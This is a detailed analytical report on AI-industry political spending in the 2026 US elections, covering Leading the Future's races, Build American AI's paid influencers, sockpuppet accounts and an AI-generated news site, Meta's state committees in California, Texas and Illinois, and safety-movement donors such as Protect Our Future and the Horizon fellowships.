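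The network's record in primaries should be read with the same caution. By the end of June, 25 of the 28 candidates it had backed had won their primaries, two had yet to face one and only Jackson had lost, according to an article reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. But some of these candidates were strong favourites. Flint, whom Trump had endorsed, won by 30 points.

Ten of Public First's 17 candidates were elected, a lower share than Leading the Future's. The two networks backed different kinds of candidates in different races, so the gap is not evidence that Public First's advertisements were less effective.

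Candidates who win with Leading the Future's support may not side with it in office. The network spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the incoming Republican governor of Florida, who later supported state AI regulations that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, wants "federal guardrails", which is compatible with the network's public position, but it is uncertain whether he would support any particular bill.

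### South Carolina and Building the Future

Darline Graham took her Senate seat in July after her brother, Senator Lindsey Graham, died. South Carolina had voted for Trump by 18 points in 2024, but the race grew close enough for the main Republican Senate super PAC to send $5 million, as CBS News' *GOP super PAC pours $5 million* reported. In November, Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, 46.6 per cent to 51.1 per cent.

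Accounts differ on how much AI money Graham received. NDTV Profit puts Leading the Future's support at more than $4.1 million. UA.News reports $4.8 million from two committees, American Mission and Building the Future, while Miller and colleagues attribute the same amount to Building the Future "through two campaign arms". UA.News's attribution is more likely to be right, because Daily Caller News Foundation reports that more than $2 million came from American Mission, which would leave at most about $2.8 million from Building the Future.

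Miller and colleagues describe Building the Future as a new super PAC "closely linked" to Leading the Future, but don't explain the link or name the new group's donors. Their description doesn't establish that Andreessen Horowitz or the Brockmans funded it. Building the Future had until 3 December to report gifts received after 14 October.

Graham's opponents used the support against her. She had said in an August debate, "We need to build data centers." A Democratic-aligned group then told voters that data centers were "bankrolling her campaign", according to Financial Express' *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms*. The attack may have hurt her, but there's no good evidence that the AI money caused her defeat. She had held the seat for only a few months, and Democrats were winning across the country.

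### Explaining the autumn retreat

Leading the Future had $31.5 million left at the end of June, so it did not pull back for lack of money. Hunt told Axios in July that the group would "continue building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions".

Sledge attributes the retreat to public hostility. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him that the companies had underestimated how much people despised data centre construction. Exit polls fit this explanation. Two-thirds of voters told NBC that AI would do society more harm than good, and in exit polling cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation, 56 per cent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision.

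The 56 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks, because it includes data centres, which people may oppose over their electricity bills, and because voters who say an issue mattered may have voted either way. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that polls before the election showed voters did not rank AI among their most important issues. These results are compatible, because people can call AI important when asked about it directly without naming it unprompted.

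An exit poll also can't show what the network's strategists believed in September. They had earlier warnings, including a CNN poll that month in which more than three-quarters of Americans expressed fears or concerns about AI's growth. But the public already favoured safety rules in 2025, before the network had run any advertisements, so hostility can explain the retreat only if it grew or became more politically damaging during 2026. A series of cyberattacks carried out with AI and the backlash against data centres make this likely.

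The network says it concentrated on primaries because money there did more to make candidates known and to shape their approach to AI policy, according to UA.News. This explanation came out after several defeats, so the network had a reason to present its choices as deliberate. But the early record supports it, since Leading the Future was already backing candidates in primaries for safe seats in the spring, months before the retreat.

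A bipartisan network also has good reason to avoid close general elections. These races can decide which party controls Congress, so supporting one side risks angering leaders of the other. In a primary for a safe seat, the network can gain an ally without affecting the balance between the parties.

Public First's behaviour also suggests that hostility was not the whole explanation. It advocated stricter rules, which voters favoured, yet Miller and colleagues found that it, too, largely stopped directly supporting candidates in general elections. Voters might have disliked money from any AI company, including Anthropic, but a shared focus on primaries is a simpler explanation for both networks' behaviour.

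South Carolina doesn't fit either explanation well. In September Leading the Future announced $2 million in advertising for Republican Senate candidates in four states. It then spent more than that on Graham alone, in a contested general election where AI money had become a line of attack. A group focused strictly on primaries would not have spent this money, and strategists who thought their support would hurt a candidate would probably have stayed out of the race.

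The planned focus on primaries explains most of the spending pattern better than public hostility does. Hostility probably had more effect on the network's donors, since Brockman withdrew his pledge and Ron Conway, a Democratic donor to the network, said in October that he would not give again. Leading the Future also plans to spend in the 2028 elections.

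## Paid influencers, an automated news site and fake accounts

Leading the Future's election advertisements carried the names of committees whose donors were public. The network's messages outside elections are harder to trace because its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, does not have to disclose its donors. In 2026, reporters linked the network to paid influencers, a news site written mostly by software, and two X accounts that pretended to be enemies.

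### Build American AI

Build American AI incorporated in Nevada in the summer of 2025 and began campaigning publicly that October. It was preparing to spend millions of dollars on advertisements for federal rather than state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Transformer reports that the group's executive director, Nathan Leamer, oversaw a $10 million advertising campaign for preemption and was reportedly at the White House shortly before President Trump endorsed the idea that November. Common Dreams reported that the group opposes state rules and has urged Congress to adopt the White House's March 2026 framework.

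Federal filings show that Leading the Future had given the group $500,000 by the end of 2025, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. That would cover a twentieth of a $10 million campaign. The rest must have come from undisclosed donors or later transfers.

In June 2026 Leamer referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a Transformer reporter, according to the newsletter Obsolete. OpenAI denied funding the group. Leamer may have meant the company's president, Greg Brockman, but outsiders can't tell without a list of donors.

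By early March 2026 the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on Google and Meta advertisements that recruited supporters by asking for their contact details. It claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" advocates, which works out at roughly a dollar each. Leading the Future's leaders later put the number close to a million. The people on the list seem to be real, but Transformer doubts that many are committed to the cause. The group used the line "Congress must act now" in some advertisements, which a supporter of strict safety rules could endorse, but its template letter asked legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations". Brad Carson of the rival Public First Action called the list "vaporware".

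Leamer accuses the other side of the same thing. On The Dossier's podcast *Debunking the Doomers*, he discussed Humans First, a conservative group critical of AI. The podcast's description alleges that Humans First presents itself as grassroots even though its early money came from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

Leamer also runs the Digital First Project, which Transformer found is not a separate legal entity. It is part of a nonprofit called American Resolve, which a vice president of the consultancy Targeted Victory set up while Leamer was also a vice president there. In both 2022 and 2023, at least three quarters of American Resolve's spending went to Targeted Victory. When Transformer asked about this, Leamer replied that the publication's funders were on "an ideological crusade to stop American leadership in AI". He did not provide a list of donors for any of his organisations,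 though Transformer publishes its own.

### The offers to influencers

In the spring of 2026, a marketing agency called SM4 offered to pay the journalist Taylor Lorenz to promote Build American AI's message. Lorenz, who covers paid political influencers, reported the offer in WIRED that May. An SM4 staff member said the goal was to subtly shift public debate by presenting China's progress in AI as a serious risk to Americans, according to Obsolete, which quotes the report at length.

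The agency offered $5,000 for one TikTok video. It wanted creators with "left-of-center" audiences, especially women who post about family and lifestyle, and supplied sample scripts about China taking American jobs. One script ended, "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" *The Influence Machine*, a commentary, reports these details and adds that viewers would not learn who had paid. The suggested topics also included data privacy and national security, according to International Business Times UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*.

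The offer is well documented because the person who reported it had received it. That person's account is weaker evidence of how many creators accepted, how many labelled their videos, or whether anyone changed their mind. Leading the Future told WIRED that its tactics were legal.

The choice of audience matters more than the fee. Leading the Future was already reaching Republicans with advertisements about defeating China. A lifestyle creator could bring a similar message to people who would distrust it from a technology investor, but only if they took it for the creator's own opinion. The creator may sincerely hold that opinion, but viewers would still want to know about the $5,000 fee.

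A second investigation, published on 16 November, found a larger operation with a looser connection to the network. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to promote articles about AI. Model Republic is published by The Midas Project, a nonprofit that investigates AI companies. Tom's Hardware describes The Midas Project as an AI safety group. Because the group is a party to the policy dispute, its evidence deserves more weight than its conclusions.

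The influencers' shortened links passed through the address mycreator.studio, which recorded the creator and the campaign, before opening the article. Model Republic tied that address to Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company. Links that WIRED had attributed to the company in 2022 took the same route, and many of the pages they opened carried the tag "urban_legend". According to an archived copy of the company's terms, creators earn fees for results such as clicks or sign-ups.

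This makes it very likely that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, but the links don't identify the clients. Only one post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI. Many of the roughly two dozen AI campaigns attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke", and others defended the sale of Nvidia's chips to China. It would be surprising if Build American AI, which is backed by OpenAI's president, had paid for attacks on OpenAI. Urban Legend has many clients with conflicting aims, and it declined to comment.

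### What a paid post must disclose

Under the Federal Trade Commission's Endorsement Guides, a creator who is paid to recommend a product, such as a chatbot, should clearly tell viewers. But the guides concern commercial endorsements, so federal law generally does not require a creator to disclose a $5,000 payment for arguing that America must beat China in AI.

Election law leaves a similar gap. A political committee that pays a website or platform to run an advertisement must put its name on the advertisement, but the Federal Election Commission does not require this when a committee pays creators to post on their own accounts. The committee must still report the payment, although the report may name only the agency that hired the creator. These rules do not cover a video about China and jobs that mentions no candidate, and a nonprofit such as Build American AI does not file the itemised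 spending reports required of a super PAC.

California's rule is stricter. If a political committee pays someone to support or oppose a candidate or ballot measure online, the post must disclose the payment. But that rule also covers only elections, so it wouldn't apply to a video about AI policy in general.

The platforms' own rules cover more. TikTok has long banned paid political content, including paid posts by creators, and Instagram requires creators to label paid partnerships. To enforce these rules, both companies must first find out about the payment, and TikTok would also have to decide whether a cheerful video about "Team USA" is political.

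### The Wire by Acutus

In April 2026 a reporter called Michael Chen emailed Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored California's SB 53. Chen wanted a comment on a Tennessee AI bill for a site named The Wire by Acutus. He had already written the headline, his questions were loaded, and he offered only a written interview. Calvin forwarded the email to Tyler Johnston, The Midas Project's executive director.

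Johnston concluded in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that Chen almost certainly does not exist. The site had published 94 articles since late December 2025, without bylines or named editors. Johnston ran them through Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text. It classified 69 per cent as entirely AI-generated, 28 per cent as partly AI-generated, and three articles as human-written.

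Detection programs make mistakes, but the site's own code supports the result. It contained a form with a button labelled "Generate Story Draft", a field for background information "for the AI to use", and suggested questions for an "AI interviewer". The site also exposed its editing records. For the typical article, all the corrections took 44 seconds, and the site published it ten seconds later. The site published 42 of the articles while its automated reviewer had them marked as needing revision.

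Real people answered the emails, including Joseph Fuller, a Harvard professor, who wrote that he had been pleased to share his thoughts with the site. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. Its *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* reports that "Chen" contacted the group in February about "escalating anti-AI radicalism". Another Acutus article attacked John Sherman, a safety advocate who had said on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks. Acutus named the clients of his unrelated video business and reported asking each whether it would keep working with him.

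Johnston's evidence about who was behind the site is less direct. He traced a chain from Acutus to Leading the Future through two consultancies.

| Link | Johnston's evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Acutus to Patrick Hynes, president of the Republican firm Novus Public Affairs | Of only four posts on X that linked to the site, Hynes wrote one and retweeted another; an article also quoted him | Suggestive, because few other people seem to have known of the site |
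| Acutus to Novus's business | Articles favoured the interests of Novus clients, including the drug industry's trade association | Fairly strong together with the first link, but without proof of ownership |
| Novus to Targeted Victory | Novus listed Targeted Victory as a client | Firm, but the list doesn't say what the work was |
| Targeted Victory to Leading the Future | Zac Moffatt founded the first and helps run the second; Leading the Future's websites share legal and technical features with those of other Targeted Victory clients | Firm, but Targeted Victory has other clients |

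Johnston also relied on the content of the articles, about 15 per cent of which concerned AI. Those articles repeated arguments that Leading the Future's allies make, but so do many people with no tie to the network. He produced no contract or payment record for any step in the chain, and he hedged his conclusion with "If I'm right". His headline was bolder, calling Leading the Future "OpenAI's super PAC". Futurism found the connection striking but "not a smoking gun".

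Leading the Future replied that it had not known of Acutus and did not use it, but that a third-party vendor apparently had, "without our knowledge". It said it had ended the vendor's engagement. The reply confirms that a vendor working for Leading the Future used the site, which Johnston had only inferred. It leaves open what the vendor used the site for and whether Leading the Future's money paid for any article. Leading the Future didn't name the vendor, so outsiders couldn't ask it.

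Later accounts have tended to drop these qualifications. PauseAI wrote that the trail of ownership appeared to lead back to OpenAI, and Obsolete wrote that Johnston had caught Build American AI paying the contractor. Johnston's article supports neither statement. Its evidence on ownership points to Novus, and Leading the Future's reply doesn't mention Build American AI.

The site failed as propaganda. It had almost no readers and published nothing more after Johnston's article, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026). The emails probably did more harm than the articles, because they misled experts into giving interviews to software and pressured an advocate's clients.

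### "Jonathan Doomer" and his opponent

The third investigation concerned two accounts on X that argued with each other. One, "Doomers are dumb", mocked people who fear AI. The other, "Jonathan Doomer", claimed to have quit his job to warn the public about AI. Lorenz and Johnston linked both accounts to Build American AI in June 2026, in *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*. A sockpuppet is an account run under a false identity.

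Part of their evidence was timing. "Doomers are dumb" appeared ten days after Build American AI filed its incorporation papers, and at first posted ordinary jokes. In October 2025, around the time the group began campaigning in public, that account and "Jonathan Doomer" both started posting about AI on the same day. The ten-day gap proves little, since people start meme accounts all the time. The shared date is better evidence that one operator ran both accounts, though it doesn't identify the operator.

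Build American AI said the accounts were not a "core part of their strategy", which does not deny a connection. In July, Politico described "Jonathan Doomer" as a "strawman for the arguments LTF felt the other side was making". If Politico is right, the account served the network's purposes and was more than a contractor's private joke. The public still doesn't know who wrote the posts, who approved them or what they cost.

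Some of the posts were violent. One responded to a warning about AI by showing an assault rifle with the phrase "we don't call 911". Another boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to clog data centres' cooling systems. The rifle post appeared about two weeks before someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. OpenAI's Chris Lehane, who had reportedly helped conceive Leading the Future, blamed the attack on incendiary rhetoric from "doomers", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

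There is no evidence that the attacker saw the account, or that Lehane knew of it. But anyone who searched X for violent language from AI's critics could have found "Jonathan Doomer" and taken him for a real critic. Parody is a legitimate form of political argument, but it depends on the audience recognising it, and this account gave readers no help in doing so. Its most extreme posts could damage the reputation of safety advocates who had never written anything like them.

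## Meta's political spending in California and other states

Meta concentrated on state elections, while Leading the Future, a network that does not list Meta among its reported donors, spent most of its campaign money on races for Congress. According to The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*, which relays New York Times reporting, Meta put $65 million into its own committees in 2025, its largest political effort to date. Before that, it had mostly given small sums through a corporate committee and helped pay for presidential inaugurations (Portfolio, *Példátlan politikai hadjáratba kezd a Meta*, 2026).

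The committees name Meta as their donor in public filings, so outsiders can trace this money more easily than they could with the American Edge Project, the nonprofit Meta founded. It is harder to tell how much of the money Meta spent and whether AI was the main concern.

### Why a company pays for state races

By the end of 2025, California and New York had enacted AI safety laws, but Congress had not. CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) counted more than 50 bills to regulate AI in the California session that began in December 2024. Brian Rice, Meta's vice president of public policy, complained that inconsistent state rules threatened American innovation and investment in AI, according to Liberal.gr's *Meta* (2025). After the Senate rejected preemption of state AI laws in July 2025, a company that wanted fewer state rules had good reason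 to look for friendlier state legislators.

State legislative races also usually cost much less than congressional races. In California, an individual may give a legislative candidate at most $5,900 per election, but independent expenditures have no limit (Johnson and Kimelman 2026, *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*). A company that buys its own advertisements can therefore easily outspend the candidate it supports. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, so it took in $65 million in less than three hours on average.

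Unspent money may also influence legislators. Catherine Bracy of TechEquity, a nonprofit that favours AI regulation, told CalMatters that legislators "see that war chest" and worry about their next election. This is plausible, but spending records can't confirm it.

Meta's ownership structure makes it easier for the company to spend on politics. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the shareholder votes because he holds most of a class of shares that carries ten votes each. Other shareholders can read about the spending in public filings and object, but they can't outvote him. This doesn't show that Zuckerberg chose the races or set the amounts, and the money came from the company rather than his own fortune.

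### Four committees and $65 million

In July 2025, Meta gave $20 million to Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. Rice leads this committee, whose first four initials spell the company's name. In September, Meta gave $45 million to the American Technology Excellence Project, which can work in several states. Both figures come from filings described in *Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates* (Freeman, 2026). The headline is wrong about where the money went, since only the $20 million was specifically for California.

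Brian Baker, a Republican strategist, and Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic consultancy, run the American Technology Excellence Project. Zuckerberg hired Baker before the 2024 election to improve his relations with Republican officials, according to Liberal.gr. The group reports to the IRS instead of the Federal Election Commission, although the press calls it a super PAC.

Two more committees appeared in early 2026: Forge the Future Project, which supports Republicans, and Making Our Tomorrow, which supports Democrats. Portfolio describes one of the two older committees as an umbrella committee that pays for all spending outside California, and puts the combined starting budget of all four at $65 million. The money for the newer pair must therefore come out of the $45 million, so adding their budgets to Meta's original gifts would count the same money twice.

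| Committee | Money in | Reported money out |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California | $20 million from Meta | $3 million refunded to Meta; $2.6 million on five legislative campaigns; about $1.2 million for Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor |
| American Technology Excellence Project | $45 million from Meta | $22 million refunded to Meta; the budgets of the two committees below |
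| Forge the Future Project | Part of the $45 million | Republican state candidates, starting in Texas |
| Making Our Tomorrow | Part of the $45 million | Democratic state candidates, starting in Illinois |
| California Leads | At least $5 million each from Meta and Google; some from the venture capital firm SV Angel | About $17 million on legislative races |
| Grow California | $5 million each at the start from investors Chris Larsen and Tim Draper, who remained its main funders | About $24 million on legislative races |

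The refunds in the table took place in July and August 2026, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026), citing a New York Times report. They cut Meta's net contribution to its own committees from $65 million to $40 million. A spokesperson called them "adjustments" and would not explain further.

Meta's $5 million for California Leads is separate from the $65 million. CalMatters found that Meta gave more than $25 million to 44 California committees in 2025, enough to cover both the $20 million and the $5 million. Meta's own California committee still had $19.7 million at the end of that year, so the $5 million can't have come from there. Altogether, Meta paid at least $70 million into state election committees and got $25 million back. The $70 million excludes its gifts to nonprofits with ties to either party, which came to millions of dollars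 on the Democratic side alone, according to Hindustan Times' *She Brought Meta and Trump Together*.

Adding yearly totals together also risks double counting. CalMatters calculated that AI and cryptocurrency companies put more than $39 million into California politics in 2025, including campaign contributions, lobbying and gifts to nonprofits made at politicians' request. But California Leads and Meta's committee still held about $29 million between them on 31 December, so most of the $39 million was available to spend in 2026. Adding the 2025 total to 2026 election spending would count much of that money twice.

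### Texas and Illinois

Meta is building three AI data centres in Texas, where Forge the Future supported Republican legislators and candidates. Texas politicians were arguing over data centres at the time. Portfolio reports that in February 2026 Paul Bettencourt, a Republican state senator, threatened legal action against a county whose leaders were considering a ban on new ones. Meta had an obvious interest in supporting legislators who would override local bans, whatever those legislators thought about testing AI models.

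In Illinois, Making Our Tomorrow bought digital advertisements and sent mail in at least four state House districts. Meta had agreed the year before to buy electricity from a nuclear plant in the state, and the Democratic legislature had passed several AI laws. Meta therefore had reasons to care about both AI rules and data centres in Illinois, and reports of the first advertisements don't show which mattered more.

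### How the money moved in California

Besides funding election committees, Meta spent at least $4.6 million on lobbying state officials in 2025, more than in any year since it began lobbying in Sacramento in 2010. It also gave $150,000 directly to the California Democratic Party and up to $5,900 each to 20 sitting legislators from both parties. It made 34 gifts to nonprofits, totaling $1.245 million, at the request of officials including Governor Newsom. His spokesperson told CalMatters that such payments do not influence the governor's decisions.

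These gifts don't always mean that the company and the legislator are allies. Google, whose trade associations opposed SB 53, gave a nonprofit $10,000 in June 2025 at the request of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author.

Three new committees spent most of the technology money in legislative races. Meta's own committee spent the least of the three. Its $2.6 million went to five Democrats, with the largest share supporting Scott Sakakihara, a former Palantir executive, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After Silicon Valley spending spree*.

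California Leads spent $17 million, over six times as much as Meta's committee. It said it supported candidates who prefer "real-world solutions rather than ideological fights", and it mostly backed moderate Democrats against more left-leaning ones. Meta and Google had given it $10 million by the end of 2025, so at least some of the money it spent must have come from later gifts or from SV Angel. Meta gave only part of the $17 million, and finding its share would require looking up each gift in the state's records.

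Grow California had different backers. Larsen, the chairman of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, told Politico that the committee was meant to counter the influence of organised labour. He also created You Can Push Back, one of the super PACs that supported Alex Bores. Counting all of Grow California's spending as "opposition to AI safety regulation" would therefore misdescribe Larsen, its best-known donor.

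Johnson and Kimelman found from state disclosures that technology interests gave at least 20 per cent of all contributions to outside groups spending on legislative races, and wholly or partly funded five of the ten biggest spenders. Total spending on the races reached $128 million by 29 October, compared with $74.2 million in 2022 and nearly $100 million in 2024.

After the election, CalMatters reported that California Leads and Grow California had together accounted for 30 per cent of independent expenditures. This is compatible with the earlier 20 per cent figure, which measures gifts to groups rather than spending on races, since groups may also raise money for other purposes. The 30 per cent figure implies total independent expenditures of about $137 million by the end of the campaign, which is consistent with the known totals.

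### Assembly District 67

Ada Briceño, a labour leader and former hotel worker, ran for an open Assembly seat covering parts of Orange and Los Angeles counties. She had endorsements from the California Democratic Party and Senator Bernie Sanders. In April 2026 her internal polls showed her well ahead of Mark Pulido, a Cerritos city councilmember and her closest Democratic rival.

California's primary sends the top two candidates to the general election regardless of party. *After Silicon Valley spending spree* (Wolffe, 2026) reported that outside groups spent $9.2 million attacking Briceño and promoting Pulido between 9 April and 2 June. Crystal Zermeño, an advocate at California Common Good, broke down much of that spending in a CalMatters opinion piece, *Tech billionaires are spending millions to reshape California’s Legislature* (2026).

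| Source | Amount | Share of the $9.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Grow California | $2.6 million for Pulido and $1.5 million against Briceño | 45 per cent |
| California Leads | $1.2 million for Pulido | 13 per cent |
| Airbnb | $1.2 million for Pulido | 13 per cent |
| Other groups, by subtraction | About $2.7 million | 29 per cent |

Pulido's campaign spent another $600,000. Two local cardrooms (gambling businesses) spent $500,000 to support Briceño. Outside groups spent about 18 times as much for Pulido as for Briceño. Zermeño claimed that 98 per cent of the outside money helped Pulido, but that figure is slightly too high, because the cardrooms' $500,000 would be about 5 per cent of the total.

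Briceño finished behind Pulido in the primary and missed the general election, in which Pulido beat a Republican, Paulo Morales. She told Wolffe that Pulido had only got through the primary because outside groups spent $10 million against her. That figure includes money spent praising Pulido and apparently his own campaign's spending. A campaign's internal polls are also weak evidence, since candidates tend to publicise the favourable ones. Even so, her explanation is plausible, because her opponent had a huge advantage in a race between two Democrats, where voters couldn't use party labels to choose.

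Meta's part in this was small. If it supplied half of the money California Leads spent on the race, its share was about $600,000, or 6.5 per cent of the $9.2 million. Airbnb had a local reason to oppose Briceño's side of politics, as many Anaheim residents object to short-term rentals. AI was probably not the main issue in a race whose largest funders included a home-rental company and a committee set up to oppose unions.

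State races can also be expensive. The outside groups spent more on this Assembly primary than Leading the Future's affiliate spent trying to keep Bores out of Congress.

### The November results

At least nine Democrats backed by technology interests won seats in the legislature after the industry and its investors spent about $50 million on state races. KALW's *Tech money proves effective in state elections* (2026) presents this as a notable victory. Meta's committee helped elect three new lawmakers: Sakakihara, Andrae Gonzalez and Annalisa Perea.

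Earlier judgments were much harsher. Smith (2026), in *Tech Bet Big on California — and Voters Shrugged*, called the June primary a terrible night for the industry while officials were still counting ballots in some prominent races. But Pulido advanced in that primary, so an overall verdict on "tech money" depends heavily on which contests a writer considers.

But California Leads had also supported several Republicans, and Senator Tony Strickland, Assemblymember Greg Wallis and Senate candidate Ed Musgrove all lost in November. By mid-October it had spent $1.1 million on Wallis's race alone, according to California Political Review's *Big Tech and Big Business are spending millions to block progressives* (2026), which republished part of a CalMatters analysis. Technology money seems to have worked better in contests between two Democrats than against a national swing to the Democrats, which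 would also explain why California's results look different from those in the congressional races.

In Senate District 26 in Los Angeles County, Grow California spent $4.6 million supporting Sara Hernandez against Sarah Rascón. Outside groups spent $9 million on Hernandez's side, while a nurses' union and an environmental group spent $450,000 for Rascón. Hernandez won. She had told voters that her campaign refused contributions from big technology, crypto and AI companies, and said of the outside advertisements, "If it's not from me, I didn't approve it." Her denial is credible because the law forbids coordination, but she still benefited from the spending.

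The spending may have backfired in Assembly District 12, north of San Francisco. Grow California spent millions opposing Jackie Elward, who wanted moratoriums on "anything related to AI", but its preferred candidate, Eric Lucan, was trailing when Wolffe wrote on 9 November. David McCuan, a political scientist at Sonoma State University, thinks the early attacks made Elward better known and voters' dislike of technology money hurt Lucan, even though he disavowed that money. His explanation is as hard to test as the claim that Leading the Future's attacks helped Bores.

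Labour and its allies also spent money on legislative races. CalMatters ranked the most expensive competitive races of the general election by candidates' spending from the primary to 19 September and outside spending from the primary to 13 October. Assembly District 68, where two Democrats on the Santa Ana city council faced each other, ranked first at $5.6 million. California Leads and Grow California together spent $2.7 million for David Penaloza. Unions representing public employees, nurses and university faculty spent $1.4 million for Jessie Lopez and against Penaloza. The ranking leaves out primary spending, so the District 67 contest, which was more expensive overall, doesn't top it.

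Rascón described her race as "David and Goliath". TechEquity's political arm had spent $1 million on advertisements directing voters to a website about technology money, but this did not prevent most of these defeats. Nathan Click, a strategist for California Leads, said that the committee was proud of its winners and that "we aren't taking our foot off the gas for 2028". He would not comment on the Republicans who lost.

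### Was this about AI?

The best evidence that the spending was about AI policy comes from Meta itself. Its California committee says it wants to elect people receptive to "AI innovation", and Meta launched the committee while legislators were considering SB 53 and other AI bills. But Fox Business' *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates* reports that the committee's platform also includes letting parents decide how to protect their children online. Meta told CalMatters more broadly that it wanted candidates who "support and defend the American tech industry".

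California Leads and Grow California both say they aren't campaigning for any particular issue. Shaudi Fulp, a strategist for Grow California, said the group wanted legislators who were not "a rubber stamp for any special interest". California Leads, which is funded mostly by Meta and Google, has an obvious reason to say this, because voters distrust both companies. Grow California's denial is easier to believe, because Larsen told the radio station KQED that the state should stop building data centres until it had more AI regulation, which is nearly the opposite of Meta's position. But his group attacked Elward, the candidate in these races who most clearly shared his concern, so it probably cared more about her progressive politics than about her views on AI.

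Meta also had a great deal at stake in state laws outside AI safety, including those governing its social networks. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and Google liable for a teenager's mental distress and awarded the family $3 million, according to CalMatters (2026). That August, a multistate settlement over social media's harm to teenagers came to $17.1 billion, according to Business Today's *Meta faces $25 billion penalty in New Mexico privacy case* (2026).

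California was considering several such laws. *California Weighs Minimum Age for Social Media* (Clanton, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill, supported by Newsom, that would limit minors' access to platforms such as Instagram. Meta objected separately that the state's restrictions on personalised recommendations to minors would make Facebook and Instagram "unrecognizable", according to MediaPost's *Red, White & Blog* (2026). If Meta wanted to prevent these rules, a candidate who left safety decisions to parents would serve its interests.

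Competition law also mattered to the large companies. In April 2026 a state Senate committee deadlocked 3–3 on SB 1074, Wiener's bill to curb their influence over online marketplaces, according to Axios' *California antitrust bill to rein in Big Tech stalls* (2026). One vote would have changed that result, which helps to explain why a company would spend money on a handful of legislative races. The legislature also considered about half a dozen bills on data centres.

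Investors were also concerned about Proposition 40, a one-time 5 per cent tax on billionaires' assets, which voters rejected in November. Opponents spent more than half a billion dollars fighting the tax and promoting two measures to cancel it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ballot measure spending tops $1 billion in California November election* (2026). That is at least ten times what technology interests spent on the legislature. Wealthy donors had reason to want moderates in Sacramento even if they had no opinion about AI.

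Only about 5 per cent of the $50 million went through the one committee that names AI as its purpose. Some of the rest surely had the same purpose, since Meta and Google provided most of California Leads' funding and both companies lobby on AI. But "opposition to AI regulation" describes the whole sum too narrowly. "Opposition to AI safety regulation" is narrower still, because rules on data centres or children's accounts don't require anyone to test a model for catastrophic risks.

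Votes on future bills will provide better evidence. Wolffe told KALW that eight of the nine winners are new to the legislature and that a few have promised to put guardrails on AI, although she considers their records more sympathetic to the industry. Even if they vote against safety bills more often than other Democrats, that won't prove the money changed their minds, because the committees chose candidates who already tended to agree with them. Shaun Bowler, a political scientist at the University of California, Riverside, expects the donors to have influence but points out that legislators must also satisfy the voters in their districts.

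## Scrutiny of safety philanthropy and of Anthropic-funded political groups

Campaigners for AI safety laws also have wealthy backers, and reporters were examining those backers before Leading the Future existed. Much of the money comes from people connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited time and money. Many of its members believe advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

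### Protect Our Future

In 2022 the movement's most prominent political donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire. He provided most of the money for Protect Our Future, a super PAC that promised to support candidates who would plan for long-term problems such as pandemics. The group started with $10 million that January and eventually spent about $24 million in Democratic primaries.

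At least $7 million of this went to support Carrick Flynn, a political newcomer who ran for Congress in Oregon and lost. A rival accused the group of illegally coordinating with Flynn's campaign, which the group denied. The campaign may have used red-boxing, in which a candidate puts suggested wording in a marked box on a public website for friendly super PACs to copy into their advertisements. The group also spent at least $1 million to help Shontel Brown against Nina Turner in Ohio, when Brown's own campaign had raised $4 million.

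Journalists often called Protect Our Future a crypto super PAC, because Bankman-Fried's business stood to gain from friendly politicians. Outsiders could see that the money was his, but they couldn't tell whether he was spending it to help his business or out of concern about pandemics, which may have been sincere.

Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed that November, but opponents of AI safety laws were still using his name in 2026, in advertisements linking Alex Bores to his money.

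### Two programmes of congressional fellows

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Its main funders are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*.

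The money reached Congress through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that recruits people with technical knowledge. Horizon paid them as fellows, so a congressional office or agency could take them on without paying their salaries. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows this arrangement.

The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon received $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy to get started and $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, another of the couple's organisations. Horizon received millions more through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages funds for wealthy donors, so its grants don't show whose money they were.

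The fellows worked close to the people writing AI policy. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led AI work for then-Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, each had one. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow came directly from OpenAI.

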